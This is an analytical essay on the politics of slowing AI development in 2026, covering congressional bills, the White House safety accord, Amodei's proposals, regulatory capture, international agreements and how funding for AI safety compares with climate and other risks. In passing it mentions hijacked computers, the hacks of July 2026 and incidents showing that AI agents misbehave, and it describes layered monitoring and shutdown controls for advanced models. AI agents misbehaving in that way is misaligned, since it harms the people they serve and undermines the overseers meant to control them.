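The slowdown that the Nobel laureates called for in Rome would need new laws and probably a treaty, and legislators can work on only a few such measures at a time. Millions of voters can start worrying about AI in a single week without worrying less about anything else, but a bill needs hearings, negotiations and a vote, which take time away from other bills. The United States Congress receives well over ten thousand bills in each two-year term and passes a few hundred.

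In September 2026, the House of Representatives had one week to respond to the warnings about AI before it recessed until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Members of Congress had introduced or announced at least five bills. One would permanently ban superintelligence, and another would require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems. But Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, notes that Congress had still passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

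### How public attention rises and fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts know about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident they can solve the problem. Next they find out what a solution would cost and who would pay. Interest fades as people get discouraged or bored, and finally another problem takes its place. But the agencies and programmes that governments created while the public was enthusiastic usually survive.

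AI has already been through much of this cycle once. In 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety and set up what is now its AI Security Institute. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the top AI companies had moved from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. The hacks of July 2026 then revived the alarm. In November the institute gave Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Britain had experts ready to write it because an earlier government had hired them when AI was last in the news.

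Downs's theory describes such episodes better than it predicts them. A funder in 2025 could not have used it to predict that public interest in AI would return a year later.

### Two kinds of window

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments suddenly act on problems they have ignored for years. Officials must recognise a problem, somebody must have a workable proposal, and the political mood must be favourable. When all three happen together, a "policy window" opens. It usually closes soon, so people who already have a draft ready have an advantage.

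A policy window is the time when politicians are willing to adopt a measure, whereas the window for action is the time when the measure would still work. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, used "window" in both senses in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the policy window was open "for now" and that policymakers had a closing window in which to set up safeguards before AI outpaced the institutions governing it.

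Lehane concluded that Congress should pass an imperfect law soon. This makes sense if an imperfect safeguard now would do more good than a better one later. The case is weaker if the only reason for haste is that politicians will soon lose interest, because they may then not fix a bad law. Requiring Congress to review the law after two years would reduce that danger.

### Exceptional measures

Securitisation means justifying exceptional measures, such as suspending laws or keeping plans secret, by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). If a leader's audience agrees that the threat exists, the leader can do things that would normally be unacceptable, whether or not the threat is real.

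Exceptional measures can save many lives. In 2020 the American government committed more than $10 billion to COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Companies could therefore start manufacturing during the trials, and the first Americans outside a trial were vaccinated that December.

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) worry more about the harm that such measures do. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Act's provisions came to support a vast system of surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to hide much of its military planning from the public.

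They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency provisions to use, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the disaster. The provisions may have contributed to the deaths, but governments that rely on emergency powers may also be worse at preparing for disasters.

Cremer and Kemp expect the temptation to be strongest with human extinction, because the harm from almost any measure looks small by comparison. Their main example is Bostrom's discussion of a technology that would let almost anyone destroy civilisation. He suggested that preventing this might take constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps through cameras and microphones that people would have to wear. His suggestion applies only if such a technology exists, but Cremer and Kemp fear that an autocrat would ignore that condition.

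### What climate emergency declarations changed

The climate emergencies that governments declared in 2019 brought hardly any exceptional powers. The British Parliament passed its motion, which required no action, on 1 May, and within two months Britain had a legally binding target of net zero emissions by 2050. Work on that target had started before the motion. In October 2018, after the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, the government asked its climate advisers to review the target, and they published their recommendation the day after the vote. Public pressure may have helped the law pass so quickly.

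Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019. The next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline to the Pacific coast.

Many British councils went further than Parliament and promised to reach net zero by 2030, although they directly control only a few per cent of the emissions in their areas. Some hired climate officers and wrote plans, which may have helped with buildings and transport. British emissions had already been falling for decades before 2019, mainly because power stations burned less coal, so any effect on national emissions is hard to find.

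Such declarations neither mobilised resources on the scale of the vaccine programme nor gave governments dangerous new powers, so they are weak evidence for either side of the argument about securitisation.

### Using an emergency to justify cooling the planet

Emergency language has played a more direct role in arguments about solar geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2006 the chemist Paul Crutzen urged scientists to study the method because he had little faith that countries would cut emissions. Other researchers then proposed keeping it ready in case the climate reached a tipping point.

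In *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (2015), Jana Sillmann and colleagues objected that proposals to engineer the climate in an emergency do not deal with how complex and contested the emergency would be. Someone would have to decide that it had begun, and governments could easily disagree. Cooling the air might also fail in the emergency used to justify it. For example, it may not save an ice sheet that warm seawater is already melting from below.

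Governments have not deployed the method, but in 2022 an American entrepreneur, Luke Iseman, released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. He justified this by arguing that climate change called for radical action. The gas can't have had any measurable effect on the temperature, but Mexico responded by announcing a ban on such experiments, which made careful research harder for others.

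### Rivalry with China as a reason for speed

People can also use the language of national survival to argue against slowing AI, citing the danger that China will build the most powerful systems first. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, warned in August 2026 that testing and approving every model before release would take years, as it does with aircraft and drugs. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, as quoted in a sympathetic Freedom Bunker article, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

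The argument depends on how large the American lead is and how much a safeguard would shrink it. Trump said in September that he would never stifle AI and that "we're leading by a lot", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But a country with a large lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken than one that is barely ahead.

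Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports controls on exports to China. But the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thinks slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. In November he suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. If the lead over China were nine months, one 90-day wait would use up at most a third of it, but three in a row could use up all of it unless China also slowed down. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could do other work during each wait.

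Chinese participation in an agreement would weaken the case for racing, but someone who is sure China will cheat has no reason to negotiate. Each side's alarm about the other can therefore keep the race going even if both fear the technology.

### From the July letter to the November proposals

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July included senior executives and wanted tools that would make a slowdown possible if it ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

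Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' decision about whether to slow down to the prisoner's dilemma. If two rival companies both slow down, each is safer and neither loses ground. But each gains customers by going faster, whatever the other does, so both race. An agreement that inspectors can check would remove much of the incentive to cheat.

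Sacks rejected this reasoning in a September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman that their two companies dominated the field and could slow down without anyone's permission. He had a point, because two companies can agree more easily than twenty. But competition law may forbid such an agreement, and a third company could catch up if they slowed down.

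Trump met the heads of the main AI companies at the White House on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, six companies committed to four layers of control over their most advanced models: monitoring by the developers, checks by a separate internal team, an outside audit, and oversight by a board committee. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* adds that the 308-word accord has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and that every signatory already had such controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

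On the same day, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order is binding on agencies, unlike the safety accord, which the companies can leave at any time.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits. Amodei's proposals were the most detailed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments before companies train or use advanced models internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, outside evaluators working inside the companies, the 60- to 90-day wait, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that slowing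 down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

The companies also changed some of their own plans. In September TechRadar reported in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that no company had named a model it would delay. OpenAI halted the release of a model on 28 September because of safety concerns, and by the end of November Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both delays were voluntary, and the companies could reverse them.

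### Which measures are binding?

| Measure | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Passed in 2025 and early 2026 | Binding on developers of advanced models |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 2026 | None |
| Frontier Act | Introduced in July 2026 | None unless Congress passes it |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Disclosed in September 2026 | The agency can compel evidence under existing law |
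| Amodei's legislative proposals | November 2026 | None |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | None |

The three state laws mostly require openness. Amodei said such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. In June he listed all three as already passed, so the strongest American rules on advanced AI came before the summer's hacks and September's warnings. The European Union's AI Act, which also places legal duties on developers of the most capable models, dates from 2024. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the main sponsors of the state laws called on the companies to coordinate a slower pace, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

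The alarm may still lead to binding law. In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI's abilities. The Frontier Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Three months is a short time for a legislature to act, especially in an election year.

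### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests at the public's expense. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice but that could ruin a start-up. Vice President JD Vance likewise said that the companies' requests for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

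Whether Sacks is right depends on which companies the rules would cover. The Frontier Act would base its audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, and Lehane wants federal requirements to apply only to the few labs that build the most capable systems. Such rules would mostly burden the companies asking for them. But Congress might later lower the threshold because strangers can download small models and remove their safeguards, and small developers would then have more reason to worry.

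Trump made a different objection, suggesting that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies. It is hard to see how the same rules could both ruin the leading companies and protect them from competition.

Some people who want strict regulation suspect the opposite kind of capture, in which companies ask for weak rules to avoid strong ones. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices reached the press. It would have overridden some state laws and required the government to get a federal court order before blocking a dangerous model, whereas the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary act directly. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argued that a company truly worried about catastrophe would not have opened negotiations with such terms. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that overriding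 state law is acceptable only in return for a stronger national standard, and promised to revise the wording.

A company can sincerely fear its own technology and still prefer rules that suit it. Anyone can compare the bills, but the motives of Anthropic's leaders are hard to check.

### Agreements between governments

After a summit with China in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a similar line in 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline helps governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, even when they distrust each other, though it doesn't limit what either side builds.

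When Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, again in November, the American treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, so it will be hard to hold either country to it.

Britain wants a broader agreement. Burnham will make AI the main subject of Britain's year leading the G20, a group of major economies, and hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, though G20 agreements are not legally binding. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good.

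*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports finding no language of race or rivalry in what 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 said about AI. This offers some encouragement because it shows that the group can discuss AI politely. But rival governments have to approve these texts together, so they would probably remove hostile language whatever they were doing at home.

The timing may be a bigger problem than the wording. The six to twelve months in Amodei's September warning about hijacked computers will be over by September 2027, two months before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the leaders meet.

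### How much money each risk gets

Climate change receives far more money than the other three risks. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023. More than half came from private investors, and much of it paid for things people also buy to make or save money, such as solar farms and electric cars. Charitable giving is a better comparison for a foundation. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors gave $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion in 2023 to limit climate change.

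Charitable spending on AI safety in 2023 and 2024 is estimated at around $100 million a year, roughly a hundredth as much. Governments add little. The American centre that tests advanced AI receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would be about $80 million.

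These totals could soon be out of date. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for making society more resilient to AI, but did not say how it would divide the money between them. If even a tenth of the money went to AI safety over ten years, that would add $250 million a year.

Charitable funding for nuclear security fell from about $50 million a year to around $30 million after the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied roughly half of it, decided to leave the field shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The American government spends about $2.5 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the Congressional Budget Office expects the country's own nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. A danger can attract a large security budget even when little of the money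 goes to prevention.

Biosecurity has a similar imbalance. The United States budgets billions of dollars a year for biodefence, while charities that focus on the worst pandemics spend tens of millions. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the body overseeing the global ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

### Did climate change lose out to AI?

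Spending on AI safety is too small to have taken much money from climate work. If all of the $100 million from charities and the $90 million from the American and British governments would otherwise have gone to climate charities, those charities would have lost about 2 per cent of their income, even on ClimateWorks's lower estimate.

Climate funding has nevertheless fallen short. At COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, governments pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries adapt to climate change. According to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), the fund needs at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, or about $300 million a year. But it had also missed its $300 million yearly target in 2023, 2024 and 2025, before the latest alarm about AI.

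Competition from defence is better documented. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid, which funds its climate finance for poor countries, to pay for larger armed forces. Because the government stated this link itself, this is one of the few cases where anyone can trace money from one emergency to another.

The conference also ended without an overall agreement, for reasons unrelated to AI. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that talks ran almost 50 hours past the deadline. Negotiators disagreed about whether to repeat an earlier promise to move away from fossil fuels, whether to promote carbon capture instead, and how to track money for poor countries. The European Union refused to endorse a text without that promise, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major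 deal*.

Turkish officials blamed Europe more. In Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, they say Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels, but the EU then objected to provisions on trade. None of these accounts suggests that AI distracted ministers.

Governments also kept working on climate change. At COP31 they adopted 46 decisions, and charities announced $480 million for cutting emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Attendance was the highest at any such conference, with 124,611 people registered for the official negotiating area.

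AI is more likely to reduce the time leaders spend on climate change than to reduce climate funding. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. A summit lasts only a day or two, so leaders may have less time for the fossil fuel dispute that their ministers have failed to settle. That loss of time could matter, but it is too early to measure.

### Who should decide how to respond?

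Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to have much more say over how societies respond to existential risks. They argue that a small group with unusual values has dominated the field. They say the field's most influential tradition counts any permanent failure to reach a technologically advanced future as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a peaceful and fair world that lasted a billion years without major new technology would be a catastrophe. They doubt most people would agree, and think experts should not build such a judgement into advice for governments.

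They also question why researchers rank AI above climate change. Climate scientists have far more data, while the case for extinction by AI depends partly on stories about systems that nobody has built. They suspect that researchers rank AI first because nobody can rule those stories out. The incidents of 2026 have since provided evidence that AI agents misbehave, but not that they could kill everyone.

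Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for making decisions democratically: everyone has a stake in humanity's future, diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of similar experts, and voters can block extreme measures because they would have to live with the consequences. They also note that citizens' assemblies on climate change, in which ordinary people study a question before making recommendations, have proposed far-reaching policies.

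The second reason is weaker than it looks. It relies on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which every member of the group can tell which of two solutions is better. People may be unable to check a solution to an extinction risk until it is too late. Voters also don't bear all the consequences of their choices, since some fall on people abroad and future generations, who have no vote. This is one reason democracies have been slow to cut emissions.

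Polls on AI give more support to the third reason. Far more Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop than want them to continue as they are, while the US president has promised never to stifle the technology. A more democratic process might therefore lead to more caution about AI.

### Can democratic procedures be fast enough?

Amodei thinks legislatures are right to be slow, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. But Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time he expects AI to go from an amusing toy to something like a country full of geniuses. Waiting also leaves decisions to the companies, which, as Lehane acknowledges, currently largely set their own rules.

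Speed and democracy conflict less if AI development can be slowed. Amodei argues that one benefit of a slower pace is more time for public deliberation. Cremer and Kemp reach a similar conclusion, arguing that researchers too often treat technological progress as unstoppable. They cite the 1976 treaty against weather warfare, which seems to have discouraged further research.

Consulting citizens also takes less time than its critics may assume. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* reported that speakers at events around the 2023 summit proposed a citizens' assembly on AI. Britain's climate assembly met over six weekends in early 2020, and France's 150-member assembly took about nine months. If Britain had begun a similar assembly soon after its AI summit, it could have finished two years before the hacks of 2026. But in France, turning the assembly's proposals into law was slow, and the government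 and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

Before a crisis, legislators could define what evidence would justify suspending an AI system, who may order it, how quickly a court must review the order and when the power expires. An official could then act within hours under rules that legislators had debated for months. Expiry dates alone are a weak protection, since Congress repeatedly renewed the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers. Legislators could also require an independent report before each renewal on how officials had used the power and whether it had prevented any harm, which would give them better grounds for ending it.
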